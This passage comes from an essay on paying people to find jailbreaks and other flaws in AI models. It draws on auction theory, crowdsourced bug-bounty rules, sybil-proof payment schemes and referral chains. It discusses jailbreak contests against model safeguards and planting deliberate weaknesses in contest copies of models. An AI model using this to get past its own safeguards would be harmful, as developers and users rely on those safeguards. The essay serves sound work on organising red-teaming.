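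The race model probably overstates the benefit of a bounty for jailbreaks. In the model, the vendor repairs a flaw as soon as anyone reports or exploits it. But an AI developer's fix may be only partial, and an attacker can use a jailbreak for months without anyone noticing. In those cases, being first to report the jailbreak prevents only part of the damage, so the bounty should be lower than the formula suggests, unless the report helps the developer make a broader repair.

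### Prizes and the size of the crowd

Researchers also race against one another. In the model of Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, an organiser invites a crowd to look for one flaw. Each person knows what searching would cost her and decides whether to do it. All searchers have the same chance of success, and if several succeed, one of them gets the prize at random. A person searches only if her cost is below a cutoff:

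cutoff = prize × chance that anyone finds the flaw / expected number of searchers.

Suppose the prize is $10,000, each searcher has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, and people's search costs are spread evenly between $2,500 and $12,500. If the organiser invites ten people, the chance that someone finds the flaw is 48%. Inviting 100 people raises it to 74%, but no number of invitations raises it above 80%. Near that limit, about three people search on average, and an additional searcher could not expect to recover even the lowest cost of $2,500.

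Tripling the prize would raise a very large crowd's chance of finding the flaw to over 99%, with about 12 people searching instead of three. Most of the extra effort would go into finding the same flaw again. If the flaw is worth $40,000 to the organiser, the best prize is about $11,900, which gives an 87.5% chance of finding it.

A larger crowd can even be less likely to find the flaw. In one of the paper's examples, where most people's costs are close to the value of the prize, the chance of success falls from 31% with two people to 29% with four, because the added competition deters more searchers than the invitations bring in. This doesn't happen when the flaw is hard enough to find. The limit on success also disappears if some people would search without pay, so an organiser who can attract enthusiasts may gain more from inviting them than from raising the prize.

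### Planting flaws to keep people searching

A researcher may hesitate to search because there might be nothing to find. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes that the organiser plant a flaw and offer a prize for finding it. If the planted flaw is easy to find, anyone who searches has a good chance of earning something and may also find a real flaw. One planted flaw is enough, because a prize for the one that is easiest to find motivates people most.

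In one example, with amounts scaled up here, two researchers each have a search cost between zero and $10,000. There is a 50% chance that a real flaw exists, and if it does, each researcher who searches has a 50% chance of finding it. Finding it is worth $20,000 to the organiser, who can pay at most $5,000 in prizes. If the whole $5,000 is for the real flaw, a researcher searches only if her cost is below $1,212, and the organiser's expected gain after paying prizes is $882. If the organiser instead offers about $3,400 for the real flaw and $1,600 for a planted one that every searcher finds, the cutoff rises to $2,222 and the expected gain to $1,111.

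The planted flaw helps because the $5,000 prize usually goes unclaimed and the organiser can't promise more, not because it makes searching cheaper. With a budget above about $9,400, the organiser would do just as well by raising the prize for the real flaw.

Planting gains the organiser little when real flaws are scarce, although it does keep people searching. In the same example, it adds only $12 to the organiser's expected gain if a real flaw is 10% likely, about $230 if one is 50% likely, and about $680 if one certainly exists. Gersbach and colleagues mention reviving interest in an old programme only as a side benefit. Interest does fade as programmes age. Sridhar and Ng found that programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.6 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th.

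The model also assumes a single search covers both flaws. If the real flaw is certain to exist, the best plan in the example is to put all $5,000 on the planted flaw and offer nothing for the real one. In practice, a researcher could collect the prize for the planted flaw and stop looking, or sell the real flaw to someone else, so the organiser should keep a substantial reward for real findings.

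Planted flaws that are easy to find also encourage people to create fake identities. If ten people find the same flaw and a lottery decides who gets the prize, one of them can raise her chance of winning from 10% to 18% by entering again under a second account.

Participants need proof that the planted flaw exists, and that the organiser isn't passing off a real flaw as the planted one to pay less for it. Before the search begins, the organiser can publish a *cryptographic commitment*, a record that hides the planted flaw until the organiser reveals it and that nobody can change in the meantime.

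### Planting failures in AI models

Gersbach and colleagues did not test their idea on AI models. It would be pointless in a contest like Gray Swan's, where participants had plenty of successes without help. It would be more useful for a defence like Anthropic's improved classifiers, in which testers found no universal jailbreak. In that case the organiser badly wants to know of any failure, and participants have good reason to give up.

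Weakening the safeguards on a dangerous question would create a hazard, so the organiser would need a harmless substitute. For example, the organiser could give a contest-only copy of the model a secret phrase to protect and deliberately leave a gap in the protection. But someone who looks for the phrase may never try anything that would expose a dangerous failure. If the organiser trains the weakness into the model, other behaviour may change too, and participants would no longer be testing the system that customers use.

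Prizes for partial success seem a better way to keep people searching than paying for planted weaknesses. A participant who can't get past all ten questions may still get past one, which shows the organiser a real weakness.

Planted failures could be more useful for measuring effort. When a contest ends without a finding, the organiser can't easily tell whether the model is robust or the participants barely tried. Suppose a serious participant has a 50% chance of finding a planted failure. If ten people search seriously and independently, the chance that they all miss it is about one in 1,000. If nobody reports it, the organiser should suspect that few people searched seriously, and should not treat the lack of real findings as evidence that the model is robust.

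## Paying several people who report the same failure

When many people search the same system, some of them find the same failure. In software bounties, 30–40% of submissions are duplicates, according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022). The organiser can pay only the first reporter, split a fixed sum equally among everyone who reports the failure, or reduce the total payment as the number of reports grows.

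### Paying only the first reporter

Anthropic's security bounty pays only for the first reproducible report. Most bug bounties have a similar rule, which *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) treats as standard.

Under this rule, Dana can't gain by reporting one failure from three accounts, because at most one of the reports earns anything. But the protection depends on how well triage catches duplicates, since she is paid twice if a reworded version is accepted as a new finding.

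If only the first person to report a failure is paid, everyone else who found it gets nothing. *Observations From an Online Security Competition* notes that researchers may spend weeks on a bug and then lose the reward to someone faster. It says this has led them to flock to new programmes and favour high payouts and easy bugs. That is bad for an organiser who has an older, well-defended system and needs people to keep looking for hard failures.

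The rule also requires finders to trust the organiser. The organiser saves the whole reward by calling Dana's report a duplicate, and she usually can't see the earlier report. Still, duplicates may bother finders less than one would expect. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023) reports a survey in which 159 bug hunters rated 16 challenges of their work. Duplicates came fifth, behind poor responsiveness, disappointing decisions, unclear scope and poor support from platforms. In another group of 56, asked to name challenges unprompted, four mentioned duplicates and 30 mentioned slow or missing responses. An organiser could probably remove much of the suspicion by answering quickly and showing the finder a dated, redacted copy of the earlier report.

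A later report is sometimes better than the first. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) studies contests in which people take turns improving a publicly known best score, and each improvement earns a payment for the progress it adds. With a list of ten forbidden questions at $1,000 each, this rule would pay $4,000 for a jailbreak that works on four questions. If someone else then reported one that works on seven, they would get $3,000. A person who split the same progress between several accounts would earn no more in total.

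Prizes awarded by rank lack this property. Zanolini and Le replayed one track of a contest for speeding up a defence against quantum attacks. They found that the winner of one period could have won both first and second prize, worth $9,600 instead of $6,000, by dividing their steps between two accounts.

Paying for progress works reliably only if the scores are exact. When Zanolini and Le tested a change that only renamed a variable, random variation between runs made it look like an improvement in 8 of 20 trials. Scores for jailbreaks would also vary between runs.

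### Splitting a fixed sum equally

An equal split pays every finder the same share, however fast they were. It gives people the same incentive to search as paying only the first finder, provided that all searchers are equally fast, nobody cheats, and people care only about their average earnings. It also makes earnings depend less on luck and gives finders less reason to rush out a half-finished report.

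This rule is vulnerable to fake identities. Dana can enlarge her share by opening a second account, and the stranger can do the same. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna calculate what happens if everyone is willing to cheat. With three finders and a $10,000 reward, if each account costs $100, each finder opens about 22 accounts. Each still gets a third of the reward, $3,333, but keeps only $1,111 after paying for the accounts.

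An organiser could instead offer separate prizes for the first and second finder. In an example from Gersbach and colleagues, with amounts scaled up here, two people have search costs between zero and $10,000, and anyone who searches finds the failure, which is worth $20,000 to the organiser. A single $10,000 prize gives an 89% chance that someone searches and leaves the organiser with $8,889 on average after paying the prize. Prizes of $7,500 and $2,500 lower the chance to 84% but leave the organiser with $9,600 on average, because a lone finder collects only the larger prize. But the model leaves out fake identities. A lone finder with a second account would collect both prizes, which would eliminate the saving.

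Finders also have to trust the organiser of a standing bounty, who can invent a second finder and keep half the reward. This is harder in a contest that publishes every award, because the contestants can add up the payments.

### Code4rena's formula

Contest platforms for blockchain software have tried to discourage fake identities by shrinking the total. On these platforms, anyone can examine a project's code for a limited time and earn a share of a prize pool. Code4rena's *Awarding* says that its scoring system should reward unique findings and make contests resistant to sybil attacks. If n people report the same flaw, each of them gets

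full score × rⁿ⁻¹ / n.

The full score is 10 points for a high-risk flaw and 3 for a medium-risk one. Dividing by n splits the score equally among the n reports, and the factor rⁿ⁻¹ reduces the total with each additional report. Code4rena originally set r to 0.9 and now uses 0.85.

The reduction is steep for honest people. In an award table in Code4rena's *Historical info*, calculated with r = 0.9, five people reported the same medium-risk flaw. Four of them got $533 each, and the fifth got $693 because the judges chose that report for publication, which earns a 30% bonus. The only person to find another medium-risk flaw got $5,285, including the same bonus.

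Other platforms adopted the formula with r = 0.9, and some explain it badly. Sherlock's *How to Score Issue Points in a Contest* argues that the formula penalises fake identities because several reporters together score less than one person would alone. HackenProof's *[CA] Bounty Distribution Rules* makes the stronger claim that reporting a flaw from several accounts does not earn more money. But its worked example divides by n twice, so a contestant can't tell how much HackenProof would pay.

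Cantina's *Scoring System* gives a different formula, in which each reporter gets the full score divided by 1 + 0.8(n − 1). Two reporters of a high-risk flaw would get 5.56 points each under this formula, but Cantina's example gives 4.5, which matches the 0.9 formula. The example is probably right, since Cantina's older *Prize-pot Distribution* page gives the same figure. If Cantina used the printed formula, the only person to find a high-risk flaw could earn 11.1 points instead of 10 by reporting it twice.

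### When a second account pays

Sherlock's argument holds only when nobody else has found the flaw. If Dana alone has a 10-point finding and *clones* it (reports it again from another account), her total falls from 10 points to 9 with r = 0.9. More clones reduce it further.

Now suppose a stranger has found it too. With one account, Dana gets r/2 of the full score. With two, there are three reports and she gets two of the three shares, or 2r²/3. The second account pays if

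2r²/3 > r/2, which means r > 0.75.

Code4rena's old and new values are both above this threshold. With r = 0.9, Dana earns 4.5 points from one account and 5.4 from two.

| Honest rivals with the same 10-point finding | r = 0.9: one, two or three accounts | r = 0.85: one, two or three accounts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 / 9 / 8.1 | 10 / 8.5 / 7.2 |
| One | 4.5 / 5.4 / 5.5 | 4.25 / 4.8 / 4.6 |
| Two | 2.7 / 3.6 / 3.9 | 2.4 / 3.1 / 3.1 |

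With m honest rivals, a second account pays if r exceeds (m + 2)/(2m + 2). This threshold is 0.67 for two rivals and falls toward 0.5 as m grows, so lowering r from 0.9 to 0.85 reduces the gain from cloning but doesn't remove it.

*The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*, by the pseudonymous Drastic Watermelon (2025), published on the blog of the auditing firm yAudit, makes this calculation for up to 19 reports of one flaw. With r = 0.9, using two to six accounts always earned more than using one if at least one other person had found the flaw, and the largest gain on a 10-point finding was 1.24 points. With r = 0.85, this was true only for two or three accounts, and the largest gain was about 0.7 points.

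A contestant who opens a second account reduces the other contestants' rewards. If four people share a 10-point finding with r = 0.9, each gets 1.82 points. If one of them opens a second account, her total rises to 2.62, while the other three drop to 1.31 each, a loss of 28%.

Code4rena's bonus for the published report happens to reduce what the best writers gain from a second account. With one rival, a second account raises Dana's total only from 5.525 to 5.539 points if the judges would have chosen her report anyway, but by about 13% if they would never choose it.

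In practice, these contests are protected because Dana doesn't know whether anyone else has found the flaw. Suppose she has either one rival or none. With r = 0.9, using a second account loses her one point if she has no rival and gains her 0.9 if she has one, so she needs to be at least 53% sure that she has a rival. With r = 0.85, she needs to be 73% sure. Code4rena's change therefore mainly made cloning riskier, since it is still profitable when she has a rival.

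Some platforms judge reports while the contest is still running and tell contestants which ones are duplicates. Dana can then report once, wait for the answer, and clone only the findings she knows others share, so she doesn't risk cloning one that only she reported. In Drastic Watermelon's example, she learns that three people have reported a flaw and adds two more reports of her own, which raises her total from 2.7 points to 3.9.

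An organiser can avoid this by withholding duplicate counts until the contest closes. But bug hunters complain most about slow responses, and the organiser may want to start on repairs. A reasonable compromise is to tell finders promptly whether a report is valid, but not how many others have reported the same failure.

### How fast the payment must fall

A rule can resist cloning without depending on Dana's ignorance. Write g(n) for the payment each reporter gets when n accounts report the failure. If Dana uses k accounts instead of one, the number of reports rises from n to n + k − 1, and she collects k payments. She never gains by this if

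k × g(n + k − 1) ≤ g(n) for every n and k.

For two accounts, the condition becomes g(n + 1) ≤ g(n)/2, so each additional report must at least halve what every reporter gets. Halving is also enough to deter someone from using more than two accounts, because with k accounts the payment per account falls by a factor of 2ᵏ⁻¹, which is never less than k.

If a lone finder gets R, the most generous rule that meets the condition pays each of n reporters R/2ⁿ⁻¹, or nR/2ⁿ⁻¹ in total. The table gives the totals for a $10,000 reward, treating Code4rena's points as fixed amounts of money.

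| Reports | Equal split, total | r = 0.9, total | r = 0.85, total | Halving, total | Halving, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $9,000 | $8,500 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| 3 | $10,000 | $8,100 | $7,225 | $7,500 | $2,500 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $7,290 | $6,141 | $5,000 | $1,250 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $6,561 | $5,220 | $3,125 | $625 |

Two honest finders earn more under the halving rule than under Code4rena's formula. Code4rena's formula reduces payments too early and then too slowly, so with r = 0.85 it also pays less for three reports and is still open to cloning.

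Mazorra Roig and Della Penna reach the same totals in their work on "pie shrinking with crowding". They prove that a sybil-proof rule can distribute at most nR/2ⁿ⁻¹ if it treats all accounts alike and must work for any number of participants. Payments can fall more slowly if extra accounts cost something. They also adapt the rule to an indivisible reward, such as a job interview. Each reporter wins it with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so with five reporters there is a 69% chance that nobody gets it.

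The halving rule is older than their proof. Teutsch and Reitwießner (2019) proposed it in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* for TrueBit, a system that pays outsiders to check computations and plants errors to keep them checking. If k people catch a planted error, each gets 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ of the jackpot. Later in the paper, Teutsch and Reitwießner derive 1/2ᵏ⁻¹ as the limit for the whole jackpot, which would leave each person with far less than the condition requires.

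### Prize pools undo the protection

Code4rena, Sherlock and Cantina divide a fixed pool in proportion to points instead of paying a fixed amount per point, so whatever one group of duplicates loses goes to the other contestants. This changes the result, because a clone can help Dana by reducing her rivals' points even if her own stay the same.

Suppose Dana and a stranger both report the only flaw in a contest. Each gets half the pool. If Dana also reports it from a second account, she holds two of three equal shares and gets two thirds of the pool. The formula makes no difference because it reduces all three shares equally, so even the halving rule fails to prevent this.

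The gain is smaller in a large contest. If the pool is $100,000 and other people hold 100 points for other flaws, halving gives 5 points, worth $4,545, to each of Dana and the stranger. A clone leaves Dana with 5 points in total but reduces the stranger to 2.5, so her income rises to $4,651. An organiser who wants the full protection of the halving rule has to set a price per point in advance and keep the money that duplicates forfeit. Contestants may not like that, since a contest advertised at $100,000 could pay much less.

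### The price of halving

The obvious drawback is that honest people who independently find the same failure earn very little. Five of them share only $3,125 of a $10,000 reward. Attackers are also likely to find a failure that five people found, so the organiser pays least for some of the most exposed weaknesses. The organiser needs only one report to start a repair, but a searcher can't know in advance how many others will find the same failure.

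Suppose Dana finds a failure that carries a $10,000 reward while nine other people are looking for it, each with a 50% chance of finding it. Her average payment is about $2,000 under an equal split, and the same under the first-reporter rule if all ten are equally fast. It is about $1,330 with Code4rena's formula at r = 0.9, $1,080 at r = 0.85, and $750 under halving.

The organiser can compensate by offering more. If a lone finder would get about $26,600, halving would give Dana the same average payment as an equal split of $10,000, and the organiser the same expected bill. But the organiser has to guess how many people will search, and Dana's income becomes much harder to predict, since she might earn $26,600 or $52.

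Koch and Reitwießner (2018), in *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, regard this unpredictability as the halving rule's main drawback. They expect people to form pools to share the risk, because most prefer a steady income to a gamble that pays slightly more on average. Their alternative selects a few participants at random, has each do the work, and pays them equally. This suits a computation that anyone can repeat. An organiser can't assign people to discover an unknown jailbreak in the same way, but it could pay selected testers for their time.

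Shrinking the total payment when several people report the same failure also encourages them to submit a single report. Under halving, three finders get $7,500 between them if they report separately, but $10,000 if only one reports and shares the money. Code4rena treats a similar effect as an advantage, since one of its stated aims is to encourage people to form teams.

Sabotage is a more serious problem. Suppose Dana and a rival have both found a $10,000 failure, which would earn them $5,000 each. If the rival adds nine more accounts, there are 11 reports and Dana gets $9.77. The rival's ten accounts earn only $98 in total, so in a standing bounty, adding them makes sense only out of spite or for some gain outside the bounty. In a contest, the rival may care more about the ranking. Code4rena, for example, gives a 10% share of the main pool to the contestant with the best record of rare findings,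 and a finding stops counting towards that record once it has five reports.

Teutsch and Reitwießner describe an attacker who drives honest checkers away in order to get a false result accepted. The attacker catches planted errors and reports each one from a hundred accounts, which wipes out everyone's jackpot, until the disappointed checkers leave. Someone who wanted a company's jailbreak bounty to fail could do the same if accounts were cheap and they had found or heard about the failures that others were reporting.

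The organiser can also exploit the rule. It can reduce a lone finder's payment from $10,000 to $2,500 by inventing two duplicate reports. Finders therefore need a way to check how many reports there were, such as an independent platform that keeps the list.

### Guaranteeing the first reporter a minimum

The condition for g(n) assumes that all reporters of a failure get the same amount. If payment can depend on the order of reports, the organiser has more choice. *Argus* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studies rewards for people who report pirated copies of films or software, and describes a family of sybil-proof rules that can pay earlier reporters more. At one end of the family, all reporters get the same amount, which halves with each additional report. At the other end, the first reporter gets everything.

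A simple compromise between the two rules reserves half the reward for the first reporter and applies halving to the other half. With a $10,000 reward, the first of two reporters gets $7,500 and the second gets $2,500. With five reporters, the first gets $5,312 and the others get about $312 each. Cloning gains nothing under either part, so it gains nothing under the combined rule. The five reporters get $6,562 in total, almost the same as under Code4rena's original formula, which does reward cloning. The first reporter gets at least $5,000, however many accounts a saboteur uses.

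This arrangement also lets the organiser pay sooner. Under pure halving, the organiser can't settle a payment until it stops accepting duplicates, because each new report changes what everyone is owed. Under Zhang and colleagues' rule, the guaranteed part of the reward is due as soon as the organiser confirms the report, and the rest is due when the campaign ends.

Any sybil-proof rule must still pay later reporters little. Zhang and colleagues show that payments must fall exponentially with each reporter's place in line. If a lone finder would get $10,000, the fifth reporter can get at most $1,250, and the tenth at most $39. In their own example, where a lone reporter would get $1 million, the first of 20 gets $100,000, the fifth $6,250 and the eighteenth $1.07. They suggest hiding the number of reports so that latecomers don't give up. Without that number, Dana would also lack the information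 she needs to clone safely under a weaker formula like Code4rena's.

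## Paying people for recruiting finders

People who could find a failure may not know that anyone would pay them for it. The organiser often doesn't know who these people are, but its current participants may know them, or know someone who does. The organiser can therefore pay people for recruiting finders as well as for finding failures.

### The balloon hunt of 2009

The best-known referral scheme was used to search for balloons. In December 2009, DARPA, the US military's research agency, placed ten red weather balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. A team from MIT did it in 8 hours and 52 minutes. *Time-Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard et al., 2011) describes how the team started with four people and recruited almost 4,400 in about 36 hours.

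The team set aside $4,000 for each balloon. The first person to send in the right coordinates would get $2,000, the person who had invited her would get $1,000, that person's inviter would get $500, and so on. If the chain contains n people and the team sets aside v, the person in position k, counting from the start, gets

v / 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹.

The payments for one balloon always add up to less than $4,000, however long the chain, so the team could not overspend.

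In most contests, people have a reason to keep quiet, because every friend they tell becomes a rival. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (2019), which describes an innovation contest that borrowed MIT's rule, lists weakening this motive as one of the rule's advantages. An earlier version of the MIT paper, *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010), gives an example in which three people are looking for a balloon. Someone is sure to find it, and everyone searching has the same chance. Two of the three each have a friend they could recruit. Under MIT's payments, these two expect $667 each if neither recruits. If only one recruits, she expects $750 and the other expects $500. If both recruit, they expect $600 each. Each does better by recruiting, whatever the other does, even though both would expect more if neither recruited.

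No other team found all ten balloons. A team from Georgia Tech, which promised to give its winnings to the Red Cross, found nine with 1,400 active members. George Hotz, who had more than 35,000 followers on Twitter, found eight, four of them by trading with other teams. The longest of MIT's referral chains was 14 people deep, and one tree of recruits contained 602 people. Of MIT's participants, excluding those who joined alone and recruited nobody, 56% brought in no one. In an earlier study of product recommendations, where recommenders could win a lottery, the figure was 91%.

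MIT News (2011) reports that the team found its rule far more effective than ordinary referral marketing. But the comparison was with a newsletter campaign, which didn't have a deadline of a few days or a national competition to attract attention. The rival balloon teams also differed from MIT's in many ways besides their payment rules. MIT's team may also have been lucky. *Limits of social mobilization* reports simulations in which a result like MIT's was plausible but close to the limit of what such recruiting can achieve, with a significant risk of failure even under highly favourable conditions.

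Anyone can recognise a red balloon, so the team could use thousands of untrained helpers across the country. Most people are probably less useful in a search for jailbreaks. But some people you wouldn't expect are good at it, as the Melbourne lawyer on Gray Swan's platform showed, and a chain of acquaintances might reach them when an advertisement would not.

### Inventing a recruiter

Suppose Dana joins MIT's team on her own and spots a balloon. If she reports it straight away, she gets $2,000. If she first invites a second account of her own and reports from that one, the second account gets $2,000 as the finder and the first gets $1,000 as its recruiter. Two extra accounts bring her total to $3,500 and three bring it to $3,750. With enough accounts she can collect almost the whole $4,000.

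The trick also takes money from real recruiters. Suppose Ruth recruited Ivo, who recruited Dana. If all three are honest, Dana gets $2,000, Ivo $1,000 and Ruth $500. If Dana puts one fake account between Ivo and herself, she gets $3,000, while Ivo drops to $500 and Ruth to $250. The organiser pays $250 of Dana's extra $1,000, and the other $750 comes from Ivo and Ruth. *Simple sybil-proof mechanisms for multi-level marketing* (Drucker and Fleischer, 2012) points out that losses like these make people less willing to recruit.

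Pickard and colleagues knew that their rule had this weakness, but found no case in their data of anyone exploiting it successfully. They suggest that the hunt was too short for people to notice the opportunity, and that having to provide a social security number to collect the money may have put them off. A bounty that stays open for years gives people much longer to notice it.

Under MIT's rule, an invited person gains nothing by hiding her recruiter and joining directly, because the finder gets $2,000 however many recruiters came before her. Many of the changes that stop people from inventing recruiters lose this advantage.

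### Passing a fixed offer along

One way to stop Dana is to fix the total before anyone joins the chain. Kleinberg and Raghavan studied such a scheme in 2005. In their "query incentive network", someone asks a question, and people pass it on to their contacts until it reaches someone who knows the answer. Each person offers the next a fixed part of their own reward and keeps the rest. For example, the organiser offers Ruth $10,000, Ruth offers Ivo $8,000 and Ivo offers Dana $6,000. If Dana has the answer, she gets $6,000 and the two recruiters keep $2,000 each. Ivo gains nothing by adding a fake account between himself and Dana, since he still has only $8,000 to divide.

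Chen, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Sybil-proof Mechanisms in Query Incentive Networks*, show that fixed offers are sybil-proof, and summarise what they cost. Suppose one person in n knows the answer, and the organiser wants a reasonable chance of reaching such a person. If each participant spreads the question to more than two new people on average, the necessary reward grows only with the logarithm of n, so an answer known to one person in a million costs about twice as much as an answer known to one in a thousand. If the average is between one and two, the reward grows as a power of n and soon becomes unaffordable as answers get rarer. The distance to the nearest answer still grows only with the logarithm of n, but the reward grows exponentially with that distance.

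The organiser may also want to be almost certain of getting an answer if anyone the question can reach has one. Arcaute, Kirsch and colleagues found in *On Threshold Behavior in Query Incentive Networks* that the reward needed for this grows as a power of n, even when the question spreads quickly.

With MIT's success in mind, Cebrian and colleagues analysed "split contracts" in 2012, in which the finder gets a set reward and each recruiter gets a fraction of what the next person in the chain gets. According to Chen and colleagues, this keeps the cost logarithmic whenever each person spreads the question to more than one other on average, provided the organiser accepts a reasonable chance of success rather than near certainty. The result assumes a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, and does not count creating fake identities as a possible strategy. Split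 contracts are as easy to exploit as MIT's rule, since a participant who adds a fake account to the chain collects an extra fraction.

### Making every account buy something

Multi-level marketing firms have a similar problem. They pay customers for bringing in other customers, and often for the customers those people bring in. In *Mechanisms for Multi-Level Marketing*, Emek, Karidi and colleagues (2011) explain why firms pay for indirect recruits. In their example, Alice recommends a song to a well-known music blogger, so she may have only one direct recruit and still be responsible for thousands of sales.

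Under a geometric rule, each level down a customer's tree of recruits counts for a fixed fraction of the level above. Suppose a product costs $20 and Alice earns $5 for each direct recruit and $2.50 for each recruit one level further down. With ten direct recruits, she earns $50. If she instead buys a second copy under a false name, as her own recruit, and brings in the ten people through that account, the false account earns $50 and her own earns $30. The second copy costs her $20 and raises her total reward from $50 to $80.

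A single-level rule prevents this. If the firm pays $10 for each direct recruit and nothing for anyone further down, a false recruit costs Alice a $20 purchase and earns her $10. Moving her real recruits from one account to another doesn't change her total. This protection depends entirely on the purchase, and an AI bounty usually lets people register without buying anything, so the organiser would need another way to make false recruits unprofitable.

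Emek and colleagues also wanted rules that reward indirect recruits and place no limit on what a successful recruiter can earn. They found two that withstand false accounts, though the first does so only when all of a recruiter's real recruits stay under the same account. The first rule ignores the largest branch of each person's tree and pays for the rest. The second pays each person according to the size of the largest balanced tree below them, in which every member above the bottom level has two recruits. Neither pays anything for a plain chain in which each person recruits one other, so Ruth and Ivo would earn nothing for leading the organiser to Dana.

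Drucker and Fleischer later proposed simpler sybil-proof rules for the same kind of firm. Chen and colleagues say that rules in this line of work try to cap referral fees, because each false account must buy the product. *Fair and Resilient Incentive Tree Mechanisms* proves that no rule for trees of recruits has every desirable property. It presents two families of rules, one of which fails against a strong form of attack with several identities, while the other doesn't allow unlimited earnings.

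### Rewarding only the direct recruiter

Chen and colleagues divide most of the money between the finder and her direct recruiter. Everyone further up the chain gets only a minimum payment for passing the answer along. Only one of Dana's accounts can be the finder's direct recruiter, however many she opens.

Dana can still open a fake account to act as her recruiter, so the rule penalises longer chains. If several people have the answer, the organiser picks the one closest to the start of the network, and the recruiter's reward also shrinks with distance from the start. Suppose, for simplicity, that a finder gets $8,000 and her direct recruiter $2,000, and that Dana has a 60% chance of being chosen if she reports honestly. Her expected payment is then $4,800. With a fake recruiter she would collect $10,000 if chosen, but the longer chain lowers her chance of being chosen. If that chance falls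 below 48%, she can expect to earn less than by reporting honestly.

For any network in which people pass the question to more than one other person on average, and as long as answers are rare enough, Chen and colleagues can design the payments so that the expected cost grows no faster than the square of the number of levels the organiser wants to reach. But the rule is sybil-proof only on average, for people who don't know who else has the answer, and Chen and colleagues say it fails for people who do know. Code4rena's formula for duplicates has the same weakness. Someone who finds an unusual jailbreak may well be confident that nobody else has it, and could then add a fake recruiter at little risk.

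### Paying less as the chain grows

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2020), in *Sybil-proof Answer Querying Mechanism*, proposed a rule that doesn't depend on Dana's ignorance. In what they call the double geometric mechanism, each payment is the product of two factors, one that shrinks with the person's distance from the finder and one that shrinks with her distance from the organiser. Tang and Zhang later showed that it belongs to a larger family of geometric rules. In their notation, if a lone finder gets R and each recruiter gets a fraction a of what the next person gets, the person in position i of a chain of n gets

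aⁿ⁻ⁱ × R / (1 + a)ⁿ⁻¹.

With R = $10,000 and a = 1/2, the payments are as follows.

| People in the chain | Finder | Her recruiter | That person's recruiter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | – | – | $10,000 |
| 2 | $6,667 | $3,333 | – | $10,000 |
| 3 | $4,444 | $2,222 | $1,111 | $7,778 |

If Dana came alone and invents a recruiter, she gets $6,667 + $3,333, the same $10,000 she would have had anyway. With two invented recruiters, she gets only $7,778. A fake account also gains her nothing further along a chain. If Ivo recruited Dana and she adds a fake account between them, she gets $4,444 + $2,222, the same as before, but Ivo's payment drops from $3,333 to $1,111. If accounts are free, Dana can do this to him out of spite without losing money.

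Honest behaviour is a dominant strategy under this rule, a stronger guarantee than Chen and colleagues offer. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao also prove that no other rule with payments in the ratio a for a chain of two has the same properties. These include sybil-proofness, a positive payment for everyone on the chain, a limit on the total payment, and no gain for two people who pose as one.

The guarantee assumes that there is one answer, which the organiser can verify, that passing the question on costs nothing, and that the organiser rewards only the shortest chain if several people have the answer. Tang and Zhang also explicitly assume that people can join only through a referral. Most public bounties break that last assumption because anyone can sign up. Dana could ignore Ivo's invitation, register directly and collect $10,000 instead of $6,667.

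Larger groups of real people can also cheat by posing as one person. If Ruth, Ivo and Dana report as a chain of three, they earn $7,778 in total. If Dana reports as though she had come alone, they have $10,000 to divide. A chain of five would earn $3,827 by reporting honestly, but $10,000 if it did the same. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao prove that the factor by which a group can multiply its income this way grows without limit as the group gets larger.

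### Why no rule can do everything

Tang and Zhang show that no rule can be both sybil-proof and collusion-proof if it pays everyone on a chain of three or more people. Their proof resembles an earlier one by Zhang, Zhang and Zhao.

In a chain of n people, where the last person is the finder, x(i, n) is the payment to the person in position i. The proof uses only the payments for chains of one, two and three people.

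Start with a lone finder, who gets x(1, 1). If she invents one recruiter, she collects both payments for a chain of two. Sybil-proofness means that she can't gain by this:

x(1, 1) ≥ x(1, 2) + x(2, 2).

Now take a chain of two real people. The first of them could also add a fake account and occupy the first two places in a chain of three, so

x(1, 2) ≥ x(1, 3) + x(2, 3).

The finder in the chain of two could do the same and occupy the last two places:

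x(2, 2) ≥ x(2, 3) + x(3, 3).

Substituting the second and third inequalities into the first gives

x(1, 1) ≥ x(1, 3) + 2 × x(2, 3) + x(3, 3).

The middle payment appears twice because either neighbour could have used a fake account to claim it.

Collusion-proofness sets a limit in the other direction. If three real people could earn more by posing as a lone finder, they would, so a lone finder must not get more than the three get together:

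x(1, 1) ≤ x(1, 3) + x(2, 3) + x(3, 3).

The last two inequalities can both hold only if x(2, 3) ≤ 0. The person in the middle therefore gets nothing, which contradicts the requirement to pay everyone. The same steps work for any three neighbouring places in a longer chain.

The proof assumes that fake accounts are free. If each one costs c, c is added to the left side of each of the three sybil-proofness inequalities, and the middle person can get at most 3c. An organiser who can make accounts expensive can therefore pay recruiters in the middle something, but not much if accounts cost a few dollars.

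Zhang, Zhang and Zhao also show that if some people on the chain can get nothing, the only rules that are both sybil-proof and collusion-proof pay one fixed sum to the first person on the chain and another to the finder. A lone finder gets both sums. For example, if the first person gets $2,000 and the finder gets $8,000, a lone finder gets $10,000. Ruth would earn $2,000 for recruiting Ivo if that eventually led to a finding. Ivo would get nothing for recruiting Dana, so he would have no financial reason to pass the invitation on, and the chain may well stop with him.

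### A compromise between the two abuses

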